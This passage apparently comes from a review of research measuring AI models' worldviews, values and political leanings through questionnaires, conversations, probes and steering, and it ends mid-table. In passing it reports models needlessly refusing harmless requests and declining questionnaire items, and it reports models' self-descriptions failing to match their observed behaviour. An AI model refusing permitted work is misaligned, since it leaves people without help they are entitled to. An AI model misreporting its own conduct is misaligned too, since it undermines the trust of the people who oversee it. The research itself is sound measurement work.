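Lopez-Sola and colleagues then tested whether a system prompt changes the answers. They tried four one-sentence identities: an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, and a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. On the Primals Inventory, the two tax identities had small effects and the other two had none. Answers to the worldview questionnaire changed more. Models moved towards the view that reality has a spiritual dimension when given the philosopher identity, and towards hierarchical authority when given the tax accountant identity. The accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed more positions than any other identity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the results for that identity because it rejected the role in all 173 recorded attempts.

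A longer, 171-word prompt set out four contemplative principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It raised scores on Safe by 0.58 and on Alive by 0.63 in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. It also moved more than half of the worldview positions, especially towards relative truth and a conscious natural world. Both views are close to the principles in the prompt, so the models may partly have been repeating it.

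The researchers also let two copies of the same model talk to each other for 60 messages, with no task and free to discuss anything. They then added each questionnaire item to the end of the conversation. Across six models, scores rose on all four primals scales and moved closer to the human range. The models became less likely to favour mechanistic explanation and more likely to endorse determinism and moral relativism. The invitation to talk freely changed the answers somewhat by itself, but the conversation changed them more. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined all 42 worldview questions after its conversation, although it normally answered them all.

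Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether these shifts matter for behaviour. They measured safety with 300 harmful requests and checked for needless refusals with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The contemplative prompt sharply raised the share of safe replies and added few needless refusals. The tax evader prompt also raised the share of safe replies, but largely because models refused more requests of both kinds. Safe replies also increased after conversations in every model that had room to improve.

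These results don't show that a changed worldview made the models safer. Across models and prompts, the change in safe replies correlated most strongly with a shift towards relative moral standards (rank correlation 0.66). But the researchers examined 39 dimensions, and the highest of 39 correlations will usually look impressive even if chance produced much of it. The same shift also correlated with more refusals of harmless requests (0.53).

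The results for conversations have a similar problem. Several models' conversations ended in what Anthropic has called "spiritual bliss", an exchange of gratitude and increasingly abstract mystical language. Safety improved most after these conversations. But most of them came from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, while most of the others came from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the difference may be due to the models. DeepSeek's safety also improved after conversations that began with an arithmetic problem.

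### A questionnaire written by a model

Questionnaires for people are short because people get tired. Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write a much longer one. They based it on Cultural Theory, in which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished four outlooks on society. Hierarchy values order and authority, egalitarianism values equality and collective welfare, individualism values autonomy and competition, and fatalism holds that people can do little to change their situation.

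Li and colleagues' Social Worldview Taxonomy divides each outlook into eight narrower topics, such as obedience to authority or belief in fate. GPT-4o wrote 20 statements for each topic, or 160 for each outlook and 640 in total. Other instances of GPT-4o checked whether each statement fitted its topic and whether someone could sensibly agree or disagree with it, and rewrote the ones that failed. Human experts then judged that 98.0 percent of the statements matched the intended outlook.

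The researchers gave the questionnaire to 28 models, which rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They report detailed results for nine of the models.

| Outlook | Range of average ratings among the nine models |
|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | 4.22 to 4.56 |
| Individualism | 3.90 to 4.21 |
| Hierarchy | 3.44 to 3.69 |
| Fatalism | 2.57 to 3.09 |

#### What a very high alpha shows

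To check reliability, Li and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items of a scale vary together across respondents. With k items,

α = [k / (k − 1)] × (1 − Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ_Y²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of item i and σ_Y² is the variance of the total score. Take two items that each have a variance of 1. If every respondent answers both in the same way, the total has a variance of 4 and α = 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and α = 0. Researchers commonly accept values of 0.70 or more.

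All four outlooks scored above 0.99, which Li and colleagues call exceptional. Much of that comes from the number of items. When all items have the same variance and their average correlation is r, the formula becomes

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With 160 items, an average correlation of only 0.015 is enough for alpha to exceed 0.70. The reported alphas, from 0.9939 to 0.9953, correspond to average correlations of about 0.50 to 0.57. The items are related, but 20 items with the same correlations would have an alpha of about 0.95 to 0.96.

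Answers to the items may also be correlated for uninteresting reasons. If 20 statements are all rewordings of the claim that people should obey their leaders, the answers will rise and fall together, and the last 19 will add little to what the first one measured. Alpha would be high even if the scale left out most of what hierarchy means. It would also be high if some models agreed more readily than others with any statement, regardless of its content, so a high alpha doesn't show that the answers reflect a belief.

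#### Agreeing with opposites

Reverse-worded items would help to separate a model's views from a tendency to agree with everything. For example, the obedience scale could include "People should question those in charge" with its score reversed, so that a model that agrees with every statement would score near the middle. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 20 distinct statements on each topic but didn't ask for any reversed ones.

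All nine models rated egalitarianism, individualism and hierarchy above the midpoint of 3, although Cultural Theory presents these as rival outlooks. Each model's average rating across the four outlooks was between 3.63 and 3.82, so all of them agreed more than they disagreed. A habit of agreeing can't fully explain these ratings, since every model rated fatalism more than a point lower than egalitarianism. Endorsing both equality and individualism isn't always inconsistent, because someone can want a fair distribution of wealth and also freedom of choice. Some particular topics conflict more sharply, such as the belief that success comes from individual effort and the sense that social hierarchies oppress people. A total over 160 statements doesn't show whether a model accepts the compatible parts of two outlooks or the contradictory ones.

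Models also changed their ratings under social pressure. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.98 for individualism when told that none of five other participants agreed with its previous answers, and 4.20 when told that four of the five agreed. Telling models only that other people would see their answers had little effect.

#### Six profiles from nine models

Li and colleagues also sorted nine of the 28 models they tested into six profiles, with names such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Structured Institutionalist". They used statistical methods to reduce each model's 32 topic averages to four underlying scores, then looked for clusters. Three profiles contain one model each, and the other three contain two each. They considered only two to six clusters, so six was the most they could have found.

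There is also reason to doubt the underlying scores. InternLM 2.5, the "Disillusioned Egalitarian", has the highest underlying score for egalitarianism but the lowest average rating of the egalitarian statements, 4.22. DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest underlying score and the highest average rating, 4.56. Across all nine models, the correlation between underlying score and average rating is about −0.9, when it should be strongly positive. One possible cause is that this kind of analysis does not by itself determine which end of a scale is positive, so the egalitarian scale may be reversed. The average ratings are therefore more reliable than the profiles.

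### Placing models on a cultural map

Researchers can reuse questions from large international surveys instead of writing new ones. The Inglehart-Welzel map uses answers to such questions to place countries on two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and personal wellbeing. The other runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), a country's position depends on ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, an index of post-materialist priorities, and an index of autonomy.

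Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe how to add a model to the map. They take the average answer of each of 88 countries to each question and put all ten questions on a common scale. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between countries, called PC1, and a second one that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, PC2. Two formulas convert these into map coordinates:

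x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

A higher x means more self-expression, and a higher y means more secular-rational values. The model answers the same ten questions, and the researchers apply the same weights and formulas to its answers. Its distance from a country c is

d = √[(x − x_c)² + (y − y_c)²].

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made this method widely known. It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories, and all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was at a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

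The prompt began with "You are an average human being" or a similar phrase. The result therefore shows how a model answers when asked to play an average human, which may differ from how it answers without a persona. If the model followed the instruction literally, it placed the average human near Finland, which would also be a bias.

Telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from a particular country reduced its average distance from the real countries from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 without the instruction to 2.43 with it.

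Nguyen and Ahmad extended the test to twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several smaller ones from China. The ten they could place all fell in the self-expression half of the map. Four of the ten were Chinese, so having American developers can't be the whole explanation, though Chinese developers may train on much of the same text. Their positions varied considerably, with GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39), about 2.4 apart.

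The finding that every model leans towards self-expression covers only the models that answered all ten questions. A position requires all ten answers, so two models were left out. Llama 3.1 8B refused to judge homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, the only model in the study built for Arabic, declined the question about national pride. A refusal to judge homosexuality could reflect a cultural position or just a safety rule.

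Other researchers have changed parts of the method. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) replaces the component weights with a plain average of the standardised answers on each axis. It scores people and models the same way, so any difference between their scores comes from their answers. For questions with ordered options, the model states a probability for each option, and the probability-weighted average is used as its answer. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the survey questions with scenarios and converts the probability of an answer to the survey's scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, a probability of 0.7 becomes 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3.

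The ten questions are a small part of the World Values Survey. Lopez-Sola and colleagues note that in June 2026, The Economist published the results of giving that survey to 25 frontier models, under the headline "AI models' values are very different from most people's".

### Which questionnaires ask about knowledge

Most of these questionnaires measure values or general beliefs about the world and leave out how people know things. *AI Psychometrics*, for example, gives language models a 57-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who values creativity, and the model rates how similar it is to that person.

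| Questionnaire | Main subject | Questions about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Primals Inventory, 18 items | Whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive | None |
| Worldview questionnaire of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 42 questions | Human nature, morality, society, reality | Five |
| Questionnaire of Li and colleagues, 640 items | Authority, equality, autonomy, fate | No topic devoted to it |
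| Inglehart-Welzel indicators, 10 | Social, political and religious values | None |
| Schwartz values questionnaire, 57 items | What a person finds important | None |

The five questions ask which sources of knowledge are reliable, whether truths hold for everyone, whether anyone can possess the complete truth, whether everyone can access the truth, and which style of explanation is most illuminating. They would distinguish Tendai from Rudo, the two farmers who share values but explain the drought differently. Tendai would probably choose tradition and divination as reliable sources, and Rudo the senses and science.

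But a list of accepted sources does not show how much weight the model gives each one. A model could choose both tradition and science in every run, and the questionnaire would not show which it would follow if an elder predicted drought and a weather service predicted rain.

The question about explanation has a different weakness. It asks for a single best approach to "any complex phenomenon" and gives a historical event, a biological process and a social movement as examples. A sensible respondent might look for mechanisms in biology and for particular circumstances in history. Two models that reason in the same way could therefore choose different approaches because one based its answer on the biological example and the other on the historical one. This may explain some of the models' disagreement about mechanistic explanation, and asking about each kind of phenomenon separately would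 show how much.

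## Whether questionnaire answers are stable and predict behaviour

A questionnaire score is informative about a model's worldview only if it stays about the same after small changes to the question, fits with the model's other answers and is related to what the model does in ordinary use. Psychologists discuss these requirements in terms of reliability and validity. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it, and validity is how far it measures what it is supposed to measure. A scale that always shows three kilograms too many is reliable but not valid.

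Models generally answer consistently when a question is repeated exactly, which is the easiest test of stability, but less consistently when the question changes. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that each model's scores on the Primals Inventory varied little from run to run. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models American policy questions, bills and court cases with the temperature set to zero. Repeated answers to the same prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a median κ above 0.95.

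### Changing the format of a question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international poll questions built by Durmus and colleagues. They changed only the order of the four options, or whether the model replied with an option's number or its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 across 15 countries, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the order of the options could therefore shift a model's answers further than the typical gap between one country and the average of all 15.

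Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring decision, where nobody asks the model about its values. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs, so that the two letters expressed opposite ends of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The five models judged 100 pairs for each dimension. The researchers varied four things:

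- whether the model compared two letters or rated each one separately;
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points;
- whether the model gave its reasons before its rating;
- whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Each of these changes significantly altered the ratings on at least three of the six dimensions. The largest effect, 0.770, came from asking for reasons first when the letters differed in long-term or short-term orientation. For power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, the same change had an effect of only 0.015.

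It is clearer that these effects exist than how large they are. For changes with two versions, the paper's formula is |w₁μ₁ − w₂μ₂|, where μ is the average rating in each version and w is that version's share of the samples. If both versions average 0.5 but their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives an effect of 0.1. This may be why one effect of 0.298 was not statistically significant while another of 0.168 was. When the shares are equal, the formula gives half the difference between the averages, so the survey test may have understated how much the format mattered.

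Reversing the order of the options should not affect an answer, but some of the other changes reasonably might. A career coach might look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does, and reasoning before answering might improve the answer.

A questionnaire's result can depend on whether it offers a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues used forced-choice questions and reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" every time, which gave every country the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the ranking as a deeply held bias. But the neutral answer could also be a product of the question format. An assistant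 trained to affirm that all lives are equal would choose it on a survey, and might still favour some countries when asked to ration a vaccine. Only a test of such decisions could show whether GPT-4o does this.

Two other tests by Khan and colleagues are less informative about models in particular. In one, the models answered a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping barely better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so this is a reason for caution about short questionnaires in general.

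The other test measured how well models imitate people from 15 countries. The distance between the models' answers and the human ones was 6.14 times the distance between countries, or 1.94 times with a prompt optimised on human answers. This comparison is harsh because the human figures are national averages, and a real Nigerian choosing one option per question would probably also be far from the Nigerian average.

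### Comparing noise with differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad devised a ratio that shows when an answer is too unstable to interpret. They calculated it for each of the 12 models they tried to place on the Inglehart-Welzel map and each of the map's ten questions:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

NSR stands for noise-to-signal ratio, and each σ is a standard deviation. σ_seed measures how much a model's answer varies over ten repetitions with different seeds, the numbers that start the software's random draws. σ_prompt measures how much it varies over 30 system prompts, which combine three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person. σ_culture measures how much the average answers vary between models. When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the differences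 between models.

Suppose a model's answers about the importance of God have a σ_seed of 0.3 and a σ_prompt of 0.9, and σ_culture is 1.0. The ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2, so the answer fails. But the usual way to combine independent sources of noise is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a ratio of √(0.3² + 0.9²) / 1.0 ≈ 0.95, so the same answer passes. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the plain sum as a cautious upper bound. For the commercial models, the sum may also count some noise twice, because those models answered the 30 prompts with random sampling on.

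The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with a valid result, and exceeded 2 for 14 of them. Larger models weren't always more stable. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen2.5-3B was the steadiest model, moving by at most 0.11, but its answers didn't obviously resemble those of any society. Its position was so extreme that it lay beyond the top edge of the researchers' chart.

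The ratio also rises when models agree with each other, because its denominator is the spread between them. If the noise stays at 0.3 and 0.9 but the models' averages differ by only 0.4, the ratio rises to 3.0, although no model has become less stable. All 12 models could share a strong bias and still fail. The ratio therefore shows whether a question can distinguish between models. To test whether models differ from people, a researcher would need to compare the noise with the gap between models and people.

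The finding that every mappable model leans towards self-expression values is therefore more reliable than any single model's coordinates. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved models further in that direction.

A low ratio can also hide instability. The question about homosexuality had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because GPT-4o and three other models gave the highest possible rating every time. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many of these changes were probably small.

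Averages over many questions are steadier than single answers. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instructions for 92 policy questions in several ways. Among the 33 models that usually took a position, answers to the original and reworded versions agreed with a κ of about 0.7. If a model supports half of the policies, that means about one answer in seven changes. This is too many to support a conclusion about a single policy, but the model's overall leaning stays largely the same. Asking the models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter made several of them refuse.

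Base models are the hardest to question. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports earlier findings that surveys can't measure their biases at all, because the answers depend too much on the phrasing. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral Nemo chose whichever option came first on every question. But three other base models, including Llama 3.1 70B, usually gave the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Llama's consistency makes it less likely that the model was answering at random when Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave it the Primals Inventory.

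### Leaning on one issue and having a worldview

Stable answers to single questions may not amount to a worldview. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a political bias if it reliably favours a particular policy, and a political worldview only if its positions also fit together within and across policy areas.

They tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. For each statement they created three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. A model with a real position should answer the paraphrases the same way and switch sides on the negation and the opposite. They also reversed the order of the answer labels, and ran every prompt 30 times to check that the model clearly favoured one side. They analysed only the statements that passed every test.

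The largest model, Llama 2 70B, answered paraphrases about as consistently as six students who answered a sample of 50 statements. Negations were harder. If a respondent always switched sides, κ between the answers to a statement and its negation would be close to −1. It was −0.69 for the students, and no model came closer to −1 than −0.36. So models often agreed with both a statement and its negation, and people sometimes did too.

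For each policy area, Ceron and colleagues calculated a stance score:

stance = (agreements / statements marked "agree") − (disagreements / statements marked "disagree").

The marks show whether a statement promotes or opposes a policy, such as more environmental protection. The score is near 1 when a model consistently supports the policy and near −1 when it consistently opposes it. A score near zero can mean either that the model took both sides or that too few of its answers were reliable.

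The larger models supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, which are mostly left-wing causes. But they also supported law and order, which is more typical of the right, and took no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models had political biases but no consistent political worldview.

Whether this combination is inconsistent depends on what it is compared with. Party programmes may rarely combine generous welfare with strict policing, but many voters want both. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore compared models with people. They scored the conservative answer to each of 46 policy questions as +1 and the liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 for a respondent who always takes the same side and 1 for one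 who takes each side half the time.

| Respondents | Variance | Answers on the less common side, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.79 | About 12 |
| Strong partisans, average | 0.61 | About 9 |
| Models, average | 0.60 | About 8 |

By this measure, models are more consistent than most voters and about as consistent as strong partisans, but they still depart from their usual leaning on some issues. Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing, a difference that a single left-right score would hide.

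Aldahoul and colleagues also found that three base models were close to the political centre, and that their post-trained versions were further left and more consistent. They conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the leaning. A tendency to agree could explain part of this result. A base model that supported almost every proposal, liberal or conservative, would look like an inconsistent centrist, and reversing the options would not reveal the problem. Ceron and colleagues guarded against this by comparing the real models with two simulated ones, one that always agrees and one that always disagrees.

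The distinction between a bias and a worldview applies to epistemic frameworks too. Suppose a model accepts an elder's advice about when to plant but not about how to treat an infection. Its answers might reflect a considered view of what elders know, or just the wording of the questions. A researcher can only tell which by asking about several crops, illnesses and kinds of elder, each in more than one wording.

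### Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

Surveys are short and easy to score, but most people use models to write longer text. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that results from one-word answers may not carry over to such text. Several studies had already found that models' scores on personality questionnaires fail to predict their behaviour. Since those questionnaires were written for people, the failure could simply mean that human traits describe models poorly.

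*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation with 300 items about assistant behaviours such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis found five traits in the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales for all five traits had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

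Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary requests that offered a chance to show these traits, and collected 2,500 replies. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with LLM judges | Human ratings with LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
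| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded. Noise in the human ratings can't explain the whole gap, because they were reliable enough to allow maximum correlations between 0.55 and 0.78.

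Verbosity may be an exception, but with 25 models its correlation is very uncertain (confidence interval −0.18 to 0.70). Models that described themselves as verbose also didn't write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was 0.12).

Differences in question format may explain some of the gap between models' answers and their behaviour. The questionnaire included both agree-or-disagree statements and short scenarios with four possible responses. The two formats were meant to cover the same behaviours, but the rankings of models they produced were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

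#### Checking self-reports with LLM judges

The results for responsiveness show why LLM judges are a weak check on self-reports. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a researcher who used only LLM judges would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire works.

One possible reason is that the judges and the models they rate have had similar post-training. This may have trained both towards the same concept of a helpful assistant, which then influences how a model describes itself and how a judge rates its replies. Using several judges wouldn't remove an error that they all share. Contreras found that the link remained after statistically controlling for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the replies.

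The evidence for a shared bias is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04) only before correcting for the number of traits tested, and no other trait showed such a clear pattern. The judges' reliance on length is better established. Their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Human coders should therefore check at least a sample of the replies in worldview tests, especially when the judge and the tested model could share an assumption about what counts as a good explanation.

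### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that whether questionnaire answers are stable and predict behaviour depends on the type of question and on whether the model can see its earlier answers. They compared a questionnaire on the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits, with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. The first uses general items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", while the second asks about a specific action in a specific situation, such as turning over cards carefully in a game with losses. In people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour, while intentions correlate at about 0.47.

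The researchers tested 11 models on four tasks:

- a card game that measures risk-taking;
- a test of sycophancy, in which others give the model an opinion it could go along with;
- a test of honesty that compares the model's confidence at two stages;
- a word-sorting test of implicit bias.

The study varied each model's temperature, random seed and system prompt. It also gave each model one of two opposite policies to evaluate, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, without telling it to follow either. It then tested whether changes in a model's self-report correlated with changes in its behaviour. The table gives the results for the questionnaire about specific actions.

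| Task | Self-report and behaviour in one conversation | In separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the self-report in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The strongest correlations between Big Five traits and honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking were only 0.06 to 0.07, even within one conversation. So broad questions can miss a connection that specific questions detect.

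When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the connection between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy, but most of it remained for honesty. The last column suggests that the sycophancy questions had influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The models' self-reports stayed fairly similar after the separation, but their behaviour had no relation to what it had been with the questionnaire in view.

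For implicit bias, a stronger self-reported intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers. The self-reports were therefore statistically informative, but taking them at face value would lead to the wrong prediction. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal.

Over all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive connection between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving models a detailed persona usually made their self-reports more stable, but it did not restore the connection in any of the other nine models.

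These results don't contradict those of Contreras, because the two studies make different comparisons. Contreras tested whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than other models actually behave more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more cautious in both words and actions when its prompt changes. A model's description of itself could be wrong about how it compares with other models and still change in the same direction as its behaviour when the prompt changes.

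Neither study tested beliefs about reality or knowledge, but both are relevant to worldview questionnaires. "The world is a dangerous place" is about as general as a Big Five item, so a model's answer to it may not reliably predict the advice the model gives about a particular danger. Asking whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge has the same weakness. A better test would first ask the model how much weight a farmer should give to an elder's warning of drought. In a new conversation, a farmer would describe such a warning and ask whether to plant, and the researcher would compare the model's advice with its earlier answer.

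Even when a model's position is real, users may not adopt it. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, Americans who discussed a policy with a model instructed to argue for one side moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. The researchers found no persuasive effect without such instructions.

### Evidence from inside models

When a model's weights are available, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe is a simple statistical classifier trained to predict a property of a text from these activations. If it succeeds, the information is present inside the model. Researchers can also use steering, which means changing the activations in a chosen direction while the model is writing, to see whether its output changes.

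Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The model identified the author's party correctly 64.4 percent of the time when asked directly. The probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the model has more information about partisanship than its direct answers reveal.

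*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) also found that models' activations represent political perspective, with similar perspectives closer together.

A model can recognise a Republican tweet without having a Republican bias. Steering gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether the model's information about political leaning affects what it writes. Tam had the model complete phrases such as "Medicare for All would". Steering to the left produced a completion about fair and effective healthcare, and steering to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers".

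When Tam steered the model to the right, it still opposed repealing Obamacare and defended adding judges to the Supreme Court as constitutional. It also invented quotations from real politicians. Removing the partisan direction altogether did not guarantee neutral text either, as the model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care", a conservative argument. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later steps in the computation may restore it. Hu, Yang and colleagues likewise warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix up different concepts, and they study several dimensions instead.

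Steering can also help test whether answers depend on a prompt's wording. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B moved its average position on a political questionnaire in the intended direction across 11 paraphrases of the English prompt. If one internal change has the same effect under many wordings, the answers probably depend on something more general than the phrasing. In other languages, steering made the model more likely to refuse or give an invalid answer.

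#### Removing refusals and restoring beliefs

*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that directly concerns worldviews. The researchers studied three small Llama and Gemma models in which refusals depend largely on one direction in the activations. When they removed that direction and repeated a set of belief surveys, belief in God rose from 4.58 to 4.81 on a six-point scale, and belief in ghosts, spirits and similar beings rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale that ends at 3. The models' accuracy on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts did not change significantly.

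On 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the models' answers moved closer to those of real respondents. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σᵢ hᵢ ln(hᵢ / mᵢ),

where hᵢ is the share of people who chose option i and mᵢ is the probability that the model gives it. This measure penalises a model heavily for being certain when people disagree. If 60 percent of people say yes and the model says yes with 99 percent probability, the divergence is about 1.18. If the model simply guesses, with 50 percent for each option, it falls to 0.02. A change that only made a model less certain could therefore look like a move towards human beliefs.

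Loss of certainty could explain some of the results but not all of them. It could explain the answers on life after death, where, with −1 for no and +1 for yes, the models moved from −0.73 to −0.07, close to the midpoint, while people averaged +0.61. On belief in God, the models moved from +0.03 to +0.33, away from the midpoint and towards the human average of +0.58, which guessing would not produce.

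Removing the refusal direction made the models more like people in some respects and less like them in others. The researchers also asked for ratings, from 0 to 10, of how much of a mind various things have. The models' ratings for animals rose from 4.04 to 5.59, closer to the human average of 6.25. Their ratings for chatbots rose from 2.41 to 4.39, further from the human rating of 2.57. Their ratings for technology had almost exactly matched people's before the change, and moved away afterwards.

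Kim and colleagues then steered the original models towards claiming to be conscious. The effects were the same but usually stronger, and the General Social Survey answers moved even closer to human ones. But on the scale for having a mind, the steered models gave technology 6.82 and human beings 7.11, while people gave technology 1.86. The steered models had not acquired an ordinary human outlook, since they hardly distinguished machines from people, and part of the change may be a general tendency to give high ratings.

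The study also compared Llama 3 8B before and after post-training. The researchers found a direction in the activations for attributing minds to things, and measured its angle to the refusal direction, where 90° means unrelated and 180° means opposite. Post-training widened this angle from 100° to 110°, while the angle between refusal and the direction for reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86°. This is evidence that post-training changed how the model connects minds with safety, rather than just adding refusals on top of unchanged beliefs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that denying its own consciousness causes a model's other beliefs to change.

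Internal evidence can confirm that a model contains a distinction, that the distinction affects its answers and that training has changed it, but it can't by itself show that the researcher has named the distinction correctly. For example, a probe for trust in tradition that was trained on texts quoting elders and texts quoting scientists might instead learn to recognise village life, old-fashioned language or the word "elder". To rule this out, the researcher would need to check that the probe still works on texts in which elders report rainfall measurements and scientists defer to custom.

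## Testing which sources and evidence a model accepts

Conflict-pair experiments test which source a model follows when two sources it accepts disagree, which a questionnaire's list of accepted sources doesn't show. A researcher gives the model two incompatible claims, either from different sources or backed by different kinds of evidence, and records which claim the model accepts.

### Building a conflict pair

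Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model trusts a village elder or a weather service more about when the rains will start. The model reads a report from each, one naming November and the other December, and has to choose. If the service's report names December and comes last, a model that chooses December may trust the service, may have learned that rain in the region usually starts in December, or may favour whichever report comes last. The researcher therefore writes four versions of the request.

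| Version | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elder: November | Weather service: December |
| 2 | Weather service: December | Elder: November |
| 3 | Weather service: November | Elder: December |
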